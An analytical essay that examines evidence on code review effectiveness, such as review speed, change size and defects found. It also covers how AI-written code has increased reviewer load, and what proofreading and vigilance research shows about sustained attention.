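The claim that reviewers find defects at a constant hourly rate is probably the weak one. Smart Bear based it on 94% of reviews having fewer than 20 defects per hour regardless of size, but that 94% includes every review that found nothing. The company also noted that a few small reviews had especially high hourly rates.

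### The one-hour limit

Smart Bear derived its time limit from its other two limits. It argued on AgileConnection that people shouldn't review for more than an hour because they shouldn't review more than 400 lines at once or read faster than 400 lines an hour.

This doesn't follow, because the two limits don't cap the time. At a maximum of 400 lines an hour, 400 lines take at least an hour. Someone who reads them at 200 lines an hour stays within both limits and takes two hours.

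Smart Bear also appealed to "many other studies" and said it was generally known that concentration drops after 60 to 90 minutes. That may be true of code review, but this claim about fatigue needs its own evidence. The company instead treated the agreement between its derived limit and this belief as evidence that the whole study was credible. The original chapter also says that detection rates "plummet" after 60 to 90 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with a constant number of defects found per hour.

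### "70 to 90 percent of defects"

Developers often repeat the claim that a proper review finds 70 to 90% of the defects present. SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* gives this figure for reviews of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes, but cites no source. An older SmartBear white paper, *Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, has nearly the same sentence directly after mentioning the Cisco study, but also provides no data for it.

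The number can't have come from Cisco's review records, which don't include the defects that reviewers missed. The white paper defines density as the defects found, "not how many there are". The promised recall is also far above what Baum's participants achieved at a similar pace. Reading 400 lines in 90 minutes means spending about 22 minutes per 100 lines, and those participants found 59% of the defects in the small change at a slightly slower pace.

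A newer statistic could easily cause the same confusion. *Modern Code Review*, an online guide, cites Mariotto and colleagues' 2025 study of 212,687 pull requests for the claim that 66% to 75% of all defects "are detected within" requests of 200 to 400 lines. The figure is the share of all detected defects that were found in requests of that size. It doesn't show what share of the defects in those requests reviewers caught.

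### Authors' notes to reviewers

In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer through the change. Reviewers never found more than 30 defects per 1,000 lines in these reviews, and the most common number was zero. The defect rate varied widely in reviews without notes.

Smart Bear considered two explanations for why reviewers found fewer defects in annotated code. Authors who explain their code may notice and fix their own mistakes first, leaving fewer to find. Or the notes may lead reviewers to check that the code does what the author says without asking whether it should. The company read 300 of the annotated reviews and decided in favor of the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes or raised questions about other parts of the code.

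That shows that some reviewers were still thinking, but not that they caught as much as they would have without notes. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* favors the second explanation and asks how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines. The chapter doesn't give that number. Authors who write notes may also be more careful, in which case their code would have had fewer defects anyway. To separate these explanations, researchers could count the bugs found after review in annotated and unannotated changes, or ask a random half of authors to write notes.

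### Estimating recall from defects found later

Kemerer and Paulk had records that allow an estimate of recall. Their developers used the Personal Software Process, in which programmers log their time and defects at every stage of writing a program. The programmers review their own designs and code before they compile and test the program, so defects found in compiling or testing show what the review missed.

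Suppose a programmer finds six defects in code review, the compiler exposes three more, and testing exposes another. If all ten were present at the time of the review, the review's recall was 60%. This method doesn't require anyone to plant defects or assume that they are equally common in every program. It overstates recall if some defects also survive testing, because nobody counts those. The programmer must also judge correctly when each defect arose, because defects introduced by fixes made after the review shouldn't count as missed.

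Kemerer and Paulk found that review rate had a significant effect on the share of defects removed, even after accounting for the developer's ability and other features of the process. Reviewers who kept to the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs. Two hundred lines an hour is 30 minutes per 100 lines, close to the pace of Baum's participants on the small change. Those participants found a similar share of defects, although they were reading strangers' code and looking for planted defects.

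Controlling for ability matters because good programmers may read more slowly and also find more defects. Years of experience would not have been an adequate substitute, because *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005) found that ability significantly affected program quality but years of experience and programming language did not. Paulk also found that people may carry out reviews consistently and still read faster than the recommended rate, so a company that only checks whether reviews took place could miss that they were rushed.

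The result is stronger than Smart Bear's because the outcome is a share of defects, so the number of lines isn't part of both the speed and the outcome. But developers still chose their own speeds, and a developer having a good day may both slow down and concentrate. They were also checking their own work, so they knew what the code was meant to do and may have repeated the misunderstanding that caused the defect.

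### Pages per hour at NASA

NASA's software teams have long had a guideline for how many pages to cover per hour of an inspection meeting, where several people go through a document or a piece of code together. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, collected records of 2,529 inspections from 81 projects. Some records were incomplete, so the comparison covered 138 inspections that followed the guideline and 489 that didn't. Inspections that followed it found an average of 13.8 defects, compared with 6.5 for the others. They also found more defects per page, but fewer per hour of total effort.

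The difference came from the older records. Before 1995, inspections that followed the guideline found 15.6 defects on average and the others found 7.4. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. NASA had based the guideline on its own inspection data from the early 1990s, so the older records may overlap with that data. The newer records are a fairer test, but only 23 of those inspections kept to the recommended rate, which is too few to rule out a real benefit.

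The newer result had looked favorable a year earlier, but Shull and Seaman then discovered that some NASA centers had recorded meeting length as person-hours, multiplying each meeting's length by the number of people in it. After they corrected this, removed the records of meetings longer than four hours and changed their statistical test, the advantage disappeared. Page rate is pages divided by hours, so errors in the recorded time make it wrong too.

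They also had not yet separated inspections faster than the recommended range from any that were slower, so the comparison tests the effect of following the guideline and only indirectly tests the effect of reading speed.

NASA's records don't support a strict time limit. NASA's guideline is to keep meetings under two hours, but the 36 longer inspections found an average of 23.6 defects, against 7.1 for the 644 shorter ones. Shull and Seaman suspected that teams had split some of the long inspections over several meetings. The records show that the number of defects found can keep rising well after the point at which Smart Bear told reviewers to stop, but they aren't evidence that people stay attentive for three hours, because longer meetings probably also covered more material.

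### More findings in total, fewer per line

Open-source records also show that reviewers raise more issues on larger changes, but fewer per line. In the six projects that Rigby and colleagues studied, doubling a change from 17 lines to 34 was associated with 12% more issues raised, or 44% fewer per line, after adjustment for the experience of the people involved, the number of reviewers and the project.

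Some of that fall comes from how the researchers selected reviews. They left out patches that nobody answered and counted every review they kept as having at least one issue. A five-line patch with one comment therefore has a density of 200 issues per 1,000 lines. With the unanswered patches missing, reviewing small changes looks more productive than it is.

The number of reviewers had a larger effect than size, and changes with twice as many reviewers had 46% more issues. A second reader probably notices things that the first missed, but controversial changes also attract more people. Rigby and colleagues measured the time until a discussion ended, not the time anyone spent reading, so their data can't separate the effect of size from that of reading speed.

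Dos Santos and Nunes (2017), quoted in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, studied a commercial project and concluded that larger patches did worse on every outcome the study used as a sign of effective review. According to *Effectiveness of code reviews* (2024), reviewers of larger changes in that study were less engaged and gave less feedback, and review time did not grow in proportion to patch size. Cisco's records showed no link between change size and reading speed, so whether reviewers read larger changes faster may depend on the team.

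At Microsoft, reviewers' comments were judged by whether the author of the change found them useful. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford report in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that the share of useful comments falls as the number of files grows, but noticeably only from about 20 files up. That threshold is much higher than 200 lines suggests, but the measure is different. It reflects false alarms and wasted remarks but not missed defects, so a reviewer who leaves one excellent comment on a change with ten defects gets a perfect score.

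According to Czerwonka's slides in *Bridging Gaps between Research and Industry in Software Engineering*, the total number of useful comments grows until a change has 25 to 30 files, stays level until 55 to 65, and then declines. The number of useful comments per file therefore halves between 30 files and 60. Spreading a fixed amount of attention over more files would not explain the later decline in the total. Reviewers may give up on the largest changes and approve them after a glance, or those changes may be mostly automatic edits with little to discuss.

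Most of even the useful comments are not about bugs. Czerwonka and colleagues say that only about 15% of all comments point to a possible defect, while at least half concern how easy the code will be to maintain. Code authors found 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third time. A change that touches 40 files is more likely to include some that the reviewer doesn't know, so part of the apparent effect of size could be due to unfamiliarity.

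### Size and effort in the same model

Laitenberger and colleagues modeled document size and preparation effort together, using data from 340 reviews at a Lucent telecommunications site in Nuremberg. Reviewers there prepared individually and then met to log defects. The model includes three possible effects: larger documents get more preparation, more preparation uncovers more defects, and larger documents yield more defects even when preparation stays the same.

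| Type of review | Reviews | Size → preparation | Preparation → defects found | Size → defects found, at equal preparation | Total effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 145 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Design | 94 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Code | 101 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.29 |

The numbers are in standard deviations. For code, one standard deviation more preparation went with 0.56 of a standard deviation more defects found, among components of the same size. The total effect of size adds the direct link to the indirect one through preparation, so for code it is 0.29 × 0.56 + 0.13, or 0.29. (Laitenberger and colleagues used logarithms of all three quantities, because they expected each extra hour or page to add less than the one before.)

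Preparation mattered more than size in all three types of review, and the size of a code component explained only about 8% of the variation in how much preparation it got. Preparation here means the total hours of all reviewers, so some of its effect could come from having more reviewers. But the link remained when the researchers used hours per reviewer.

The model predicts the number of defects found, and a larger component probably has more defects to find. A weak direct effect of size on that number is therefore compatible with a steep fall in recall, the share of defects that reviewers find, so the result doesn't show that long components can be reviewed as well as short ones.

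The fixed-time search model predicts this result when reviewers read quickly, because their time runs out while many defects are still unfound. Lucent's reviewers probably did read quickly. The median code component had 1,450 lines, not counting comments, and the reviewers' combined preparation time was usually between two and eight hours. Even with eight hours, each member of a three-person team would have had to read about 540 lines an hour to cover a component of that size, well above the rate that Kemerer and Paulk found effective.

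To test whether size still lowers recall at a given reading speed, we can compare reviews in which both the lines and the hours double. Assuming larger components have as many defects per line as smaller ones, recall stays the same if the number of defects found also doubles. If it less than doubles, something about long work is making review worse, perhaps fatigue. Laitenberger and colleagues suspected fatigue because preparation time leveled off as documents grew. That shows reviewers took less time per page, but not that they found fewer defects in the time they worked. Their coefficients don't settle the question either, because they are in standard deviations, which don't translate directly into doublings.

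These records support giving reviewers more time per line, with the best evidence coming from Kemerer and Paulk, but they leave open whether size has any further effect on recall. Smart Bear's advice to read slowly is therefore better supported than its most famous advice, to keep changes under 200 lines. A team that keeps its changes that small can still be reading them too fast, for example at 1,000 lines an hour.

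## Reviewer load when AI writes the code

A team can keep every change under 200 lines and still overwhelm its reviewers with too many of them. So the advice to review 200 to 400 lines at a time doesn't reduce reviewer load unless something also limits the number of changes. AI has made the problem much more pressing because it writes code far faster than people can read it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is probably an extreme case. According to Infobae's October 2026 article on the company's securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If engineers used to spend 30 minutes reviewing every 100 lines of each other's code, the same hours spread over 45 times as much code would leave 40 seconds per 100 lines. Under the search formula (with c = 10), recall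 would fall from 95% to 6%. Lines of code are a poor measure of how much there is to check, so the real problem is probably smaller. But longer hours could not close a gap anywhere near that size, so such a company has to decide which code people will read at all.

### Review records from one company

The best measurements of load come from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests from the company, covering January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

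The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human-written review comment | about 39% | about 21% |
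| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests with a human-written comment fell by almost half, but the total tripled, so the number with one still rose by about two-thirds. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This resembles the search model's reviewer with a fixed hour, except that the hour is spread over a queue of changes instead of the lines of a single change.

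A reviewer may read the code carefully, find nothing wrong, and approve it without comment, so these figures don't show how closely anyone read. Some of the fall in human review also came from company policy, because late in the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

Pull requests that got human comments also took longer to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered sooner, mostly because fewer pull requests got human comments.

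The amount of code seems to have mattered more than who wrote it. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labeled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as the others, and they drew about 9% more human comments. So reviewers don't seem to have read AI-written code less carefully than human-written code. The reduction in review more likely came from the length of the queue and the company's response to it.

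### What developers say about their reviews

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. They chose most interviewees for their heavy review loads, but drew the survey sample at random from people who had recently commented on code. The survey ran in July and August 2026.

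| Experience | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI-assisted coding | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| A change was merged before the reviewer could review it | 15% | 19% | 14% |

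Nearly half of developers said they see oversized changes in at least half of their reviews. Many also said that their reviews had become shallower. One interviewee complained that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs," and another said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review." The survey gives much weaker evidence that people increasingly skip review altogether. The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance.

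Developers also reported more fatigue. Fifty-six percent said code review drained them more than before, while 24% disagreed, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it. Fifty-six percent also found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews than before AI-assisted coding, while 22% found it easier.

These answers rely on people's memories of how they used to work. Only 9% of the people Newman and colleagues emailed gave usable answers, and developers who were unhappy with review may have been more likely to reply. The interviews and survey also disagreed in places. Interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments and repeated mistakes, but survey respondents said both happened less often than before. Newman and colleagues suggest people with heavy review loads may run into these problems more often.

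*We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* compares the size of pull requests in two similar projects at the software firm Lunar Logic. The average pull request had 232 lines (median 66) in the project where developers used AI mainly for autocomplete, and 817 lines (median 210) in the one where Claude wrote the code. The article's full title also includes the claim that the firm now catches fewer bugs, but the article has no data on bugs.

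### AI-written and human-written changes in the same projects

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests by AI coding agents, using the public collection AIDev. Of 33,596 in popular open-source projects, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI reviewers, and 16% had at least one comment from a person.

In the projects for which Duma and colleagues had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people commented on the two kinds about as often (30.1% and 30.8%). However, about a quarter of the human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written ones. Excluding those instructions and commands to other automated tools, the pull requests that people commented on had an average of 1.4 human comments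 when AI wrote the code and 2.4 when a person did.

These records don't show how many pull requests got a substantive human review. The remaining comments include "lgtm" (looks good to me) and "thanks," so the share with substantive comments must be lower than 30%. But Duma and colleagues counted silent approvals as no review, so people may have read more of the code than the records suggest. They also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

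An earlier comparison found that projects treated pull requests made with and without AI similarly. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 pull requests made in early 2025 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 567 that the same developers had made without it. Projects merged 84% of the AI-assisted requests and 91% of the others. Among merged requests, 55% of the AI-assisted ones and 59% of the others needed no revision. The median time to merge was 1.2 hours with AI and 1.0 without, so quick acceptance isn't limited to AI-written code.

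Reviewers may become more lenient toward AI-written code with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests in AIDev. They approved in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Their inline comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

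Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers approve by reflex after seeing a lot of acceptable code. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find nothing wrong approve the code and say little about it. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They found that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which suggests that better agents aren't the whole explanation. But each reviewer's experience grows over time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

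The median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes time in the queue, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers read more slowly or carefully.

### Who does the extra work

AI makes it easy to write a code change but not to check whether it is any good. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. They use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when generated code arrives without a rationale, proper checks or an owner. Respondents were willing to review AI-written code if the author kept the change narrow, explained it, tested it, answered questions and took responsibility for it afterwards.

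The evidence on review effort per change is less clear. At the company in He's study, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than comparable ones by the same author, but they didn't go through more rounds of review. Rahman and colleagues cite a larger study by Zhong and colleagues, of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code. Both effects are small compared with a doubling in the number of pull requests per reviewer.

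Reviewers seem to handle part of this load by spending more time on it. In Newman's survey, 34% of respondents said they were setting aside more time for review. Some projects have tried to shift the work back to contributors. Rahman and colleagues report that Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub, and that 74% of those policies required human involvement in the contribution.

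### When AI reviewers join in

The evidence that AI reviewers reduce human reviewers' workload is poor. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied the arrival of GitHub's Copilot Reviewer in 2025. They compared 689 maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) who used it with 1,902 who didn't. After the AI reviewer arrived, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each.

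Xu and colleagues argue that quick automated feedback encourages people to submit more code. Human-written pull requests jumped in the first month but later fell below the comparison group's level, while pull requests from bots kept rising. Most of these bots were simple rule-based programs, not AI coding agents. But maintainers chose when to start using the tool, and some may have done so because they were already getting busier, which could also explain the initial jump.

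Copilot's reviews had a mixed effect on merge speed. At any given moment, human-written pull requests that Copilot had reviewed were about 4% more likely to be merged than pull requests it hadn't reviewed, while reviewed pull requests from bots were about 21% less likely. The advantage shrank as changes got larger.

Developers in Newman's survey liked AI review, with 78% saying it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% saying it had made them faster. But those who used it had no less trouble keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, and if anything slightly more. This is most likely because overloaded people turn to AI for help, so it doesn't show that the tools add to the load. The tools do create some work, though, as 28% of respondents said that AI feedback was hard or slow to verify at least half the time.

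Noisy comments from automated reviewers may be part of the problem. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects in the AIDev dataset merged 45% of the pull requests with comments only from automated reviewers, against 68% of those with comments only from people. It then examined 98 abandoned pull requests from the first group. In 60% of them, at most 30% of the comments raised what it counted as a real concern, such as a crash, a security hole or a design problem.

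It's doubtful that the noise caused the abandonment. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't measure noise in merged pull requests, so there is nothing to compare the 60% with. People may also not bother to comment on a change they don't intend to accept. And merging doesn't measure human effort, so a noisy AI reviewer could still save people time if its few good comments replaced a lot of reading.

A more direct test of AI help is whether reviewers find more of the serious defects when they use it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which AI-assisted reviewers reported a greater number of minor issues but not of severe ones. Such help could make a review look more thorough without making the code much safer.

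### Is lighter review a mistake?

None of these studies measures how many defects reviewers miss as their load rises. Baum's experiment comes closest. Reviewers found fewer planted defects in their second large change than in their first, mostly because they stopped sooner. But two large reviews in one sitting are very different from a queue that doubles over a year. To measure the effect directly, a company could plant defects in its own pull requests and give randomly chosen reviewers a shorter queue.

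He and colleagues looked for indirect signs of missed defects. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But teams fix most bugs without undoing the whole change, and some bugs stay hidden for a long time. By the end of the study, AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones that reviewers had missed.

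Lighter review could also be sensible because many AI-written changes are routine. In Watanabe's sample, 22% of the AI-assisted pull requests involved documentation, compared with 14% of the others, and 19% involved tests, compared with 5%. If routine changes contain fewer defects, they justify less reading time. In the earlier example, where each defect found saves 50 minutes of repair, code with 2 defects per 100 lines was worth reading for about 23 minutes per 100 lines. With 0.2 defects per 100 lines, even the first minute of reading saves only as much time as it takes.

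Routine work is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. At the company in He's study, feature and bug-fix pull requests grew faster than the total, although this classification relies on titles, which AI tools may write differently from people. Watanabe and colleagues found that bug fixes and new features made up about the same share of AI-assisted pull requests as of the others. When developers revised AI-assisted pull requests before merging them, they were fixing bugs 48% of the time. The developers in Newman's survey also said that their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, which suggests that they weren't just choosing to skim easy changes.

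Lighter review can also be the right decision even though it lets more defects through. When there is a backlog, every minute spent on one change delays another. If a minute of reviewing must therefore catch twice as many defects to be worthwhile, the reviewer in the example should stop after about 16 minutes per 100 lines instead of 23. Recall then falls from 90% to 80%, so the reviewer misses twice as many defects.

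## Proofreading and sustained attention

Proofreading looks ideal for testing whether length itself lowers recall, because researchers can easily plant misspellings in a text of any length. Yet hardly anyone seems to have compared recall for the same errors in a short document and a long one. *What impacts success in proofreading?* (Mouthaan and Vitello, 2022) reviews research on how a text's features affect proofreading. It covers line length, spacing, alignment, type size, typeface, and properties of the words, such as how common or predictable they are, but not document length. It does suggest sending proofreaders shorter sections, but only as a tentative remedy for texts with awkward formatting that can't be changed.

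In a companion review, Vitello (2022) found 26 experiments that compared proofreading on screen and on paper. Task duration varied a lot across the experiments, but so did the screens and topics, so comparing the experiments wouldn't isolate the effect of length.

*Effects of Line Length, Line Spacing, and Line Number on Proofreading Performance* tested proofreading of Chinese text with different numbers of lines on the screen, so it bears only indirectly on output length. The number of lines affected the time people took and the share of typos they found. People who scrolled more spent less time and found fewer typos, which looks like the familiar effect of reading faster.

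### From the first page to the last

Without a direct test, the next best evidence is whether people find fewer errors as they get further into a document. In *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency*, Ahr (1959) had 216 students at the University of New Mexico proofread 15 pages from a book about Canada. Ahr planted typing errors in randomly chosen words by leaving out a letter, swapping two neighboring letters or replacing one letter with another. The students worked within a normal class period and could not go through the text a second time.

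The proofreaders found about 82% of the errors in the first five pages and 80% in each of the next two sets of five, averaged across the three types of error. Ahr was studying something else and did not test this difference. The errors also differed from page to page, so if the later ones were easier to find, they could have hidden a small decline.

In *Why are four eyes better than two?*, Nihei, Terashima and colleagues (2002) gave a ten-page Japanese proof with 20 planted errors to 16 students working alone. The students found 6.3 errors on average, and their results in the first and second halves did not differ significantly.

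These results make a steep fall in error detection within the first 10 or 15 pages unlikely, at least for errors like these. They are weak evidence about long documents, because Nihei's students finished in 18 minutes on average, and a class period is much shorter than it takes to proofread a book or a long report.

### Errors in a word and errors across a text

A proofreader can mark "recieve" as wrong without reading anything else. But if a report gives a trial's enrollment as 412 patients on one page and 421 on another, the error is delocalized, like the swapped arguments in Baum's code experiment.

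*Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (Shafto, 2015) measured how much harder errors are to find when they depend on context. Twenty-four young adults and 24 people aged 64 to 79 read passages of about 350 words, each with eight spelling errors, eight grammar errors and eight meaning errors. Typical meaning errors were "moon" in place of "sun" and "smokers" swapped with "nonsmokers." Participants had seven minutes per passage and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the meaning errors.

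Not noticing errors explains only some of those failures. In other passages, Shafto printed every error in bold italics, and participants still corrected only 83% of them, up from 59% when they had to find the errors themselves. This limit resembles the ceiling on recall in the search model.

The harder passages, which came from psychology textbooks, did not significantly lower overall accuracy, but they widened the gap between younger and older readers. Older readers were as good as younger ones at finding spelling errors but worse at finding errors of grammar and meaning. Shafto also cites earlier experiments in which background noise made people worse at finding contextual errors but not misspellings. So if long documents wear down attention, reviewers should start missing errors of meaning first.

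Misspellings are not always easier to find, however. Nihei's students, who weren't told what kinds of errors to expect, found 39% of the contextual errors but only 24% of the errors within words. Nihei and colleagues think that people normally read for meaning and mentally repair a damaged word without noticing. English readers do this too. In an experiment described in the Psychonomic Society's *Seeing not just any evil*, participants judging whether anything was wrong with a sentence missed a repeated noun about 10% of the time but a repeated "the" about 54%.

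Among Nihei's students, those who took longer found more contextual errors (a correlation of 0.51) but tended to find fewer errors within words (−0.49, just short of statistical significance). Reading for meaning could also explain this difference. Extra time may help only with the kind of error that the reader spends it on, and someone who slows down to follow the argument could become worse at spotting typos. But with only 16 students, neither correlation is precise, and weaker readers may just be slower.

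Asano and Yokosawa (2007), in *Factors affecting the efficiency of proofreading*, looked more directly at span, the amount of text needed to recognize a word as wrong. They compared it with other properties of wrong words, including position in the sentence and similarity in sound to the right word. For novices and professionals combined, span had an especially large influence on detection, presumably because wider spans are harder to check.

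None of this tests contradictions that lie many pages apart. Shafto's passages would each fit on a single page, and a reader can catch most swapped words from the surrounding sentence or from general knowledge. The nearest evidence is a study by Zabrucky and colleagues, which Shafto cites, in which older adults noticed surface errors and false statements about the world as well as younger adults did. The older adults were worse at noticing that a text contradicted itself, especially when the conflicting statements were not adjacent.

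### Mackworth's clock

Most of what psychologists know about attention over long periods comes from tasks other than proofreading. In 1948, Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a clock hand for two hours. The hand moved 0.3 inches every second, but 24 times an hour, at irregular intervals, it made a double step, which participants had to report.

According to Ahr's summary, participants detected 84.3% of the double steps in the first half hour, 74.2% in the second, 73.2% in the third and 72.0% in the last. Most of this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, came between the first half hour and the second.

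*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline in vigilance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

### Failing to notice and declining to report

Detections can fall because people become worse at telling signals from everything else, or because they become less willing to report something they aren't sure about. Signal detection theory, which researchers began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, uses false alarms as well as detections to distinguish the two.

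Suppose we can score how wrong each sentence in a document seems to a proofreader. Correct sentences score 0 on average and faulty ones score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The proofreader reports any sentence that scores above 1, a cutoff called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so here it is 2.

| Condition of the proofreader | Faulty sentences reported | Sound sentences reported |
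|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 16% |
| More reluctant to report (cutoff rises to 1.5) | 69% | 7% |
| Less sensitive (faulty sentences average only 1.5) | 69% | 16% |
| Inattentive during 18% of sentences | 69% | 13% |

Recall falls by the same amount in each of the last three rows, but the remedies differ. A proofreader who is reluctant to report errors needs encouragement to report doubtful cases, which Baum and colleagues gave their participants. One who has lost sensitivity may need rest, and one whose mind keeps wandering may only need an interruption.

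The proofreader in the last row is as sensitive as ever when paying attention, but the usual calculation, which assumes constant attention, would give a d′ of about 1.6 instead of 2. Lapses can therefore look like a loss of sensitivity combined with some reluctance.

Researchers have disagreed about sensitivity for sixty years. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that their participants' criterion rose during a watch while sensitivity held steady, but Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found that sensitivity fell. In the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity declines only when events come quickly and people have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995, Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found a decline in the vast majority, across a much wider range of tasks than Parasuraman had proposed.

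Some of those declines may be artifacts. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms, even at the start. If their criterion then rises, detections fall but false alarms can barely fall any further, which looks like lost sensitivity. In 2016, David Thomson and colleagues showed how this could happen by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a series of words. For one group, the series included names of animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers counted only responses to these decoys as false alarms, the criterion still rose but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Critics object that the researchers ignored much of the older research.

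More recent experiments estimate lapses separately. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, tested 99 young adults and found evidence of a higher criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. The later *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* tested 356 people and again found a higher criterion and more lapses, but strong evidence against any loss of sensitivity. The conditions should have favored such a loss, because trials came at a forced pace of 40 a minute and visual noise made the stimuli hard to judge. A reanalysis of data from an earlier study also traced an apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified statistical model. A higher criterion and more lapses therefore now look like the better-supported explanations, although they may not cover every task.

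### Depleted or distracted

One explanation for lapses in attention is that watching closely uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can replace it. Another explanation is that monotony lets the mind wander, so the watcher stops trying without deciding to.

In 1997, Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed a version of the second explanation, which researchers call mindlessness. Grier, Warm and colleagues tested it in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003) by measuring how much workload and stress people felt during vigilance tasks. People who had mentally withdrawn from a task would presumably not find it demanding. Grier and colleagues concluded that vigilance takes effort. But a dull task can feel exhausting because people have to keep pulling their attention back to it, so high effort ratings don't rule out mind-wandering.

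A simple depletion account does not easily explain why brief interruptions and feedback help. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline, even though it gave people very little rest. Feedback also helped in Mackworth's experiments, and it gives people no rest at all. The depleted resource may recover quickly, or interruptions and feedback may work by bringing a wandering mind back to the task. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation covers all the findings and that several causes often operate together.

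Neither account directly explains why people become more reluctant to report signals. The review suggests that people tend to begin a watch by overestimating how often signals will appear, then cut back their reports to match when few do. Angus Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported this idea.

### When there is little to find

In watchkeeping experiments, people miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, as they should if expectations affect detection. Ahr cites a radar experiment by James Deese and Elizabeth Ormond in which observers detected 46% of targets when 10 appeared each hour and 88% when 40 did. In another study, people checking dial settings caught about 81% of errors when under 2% of the settings were wrong, and about 95% when 21% were.

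Reluctance to report a target seems to be a large part of the reason. Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun varied the share of displays containing a target from 2% to 36%, and people made more detections and more false alarms when targets were common.

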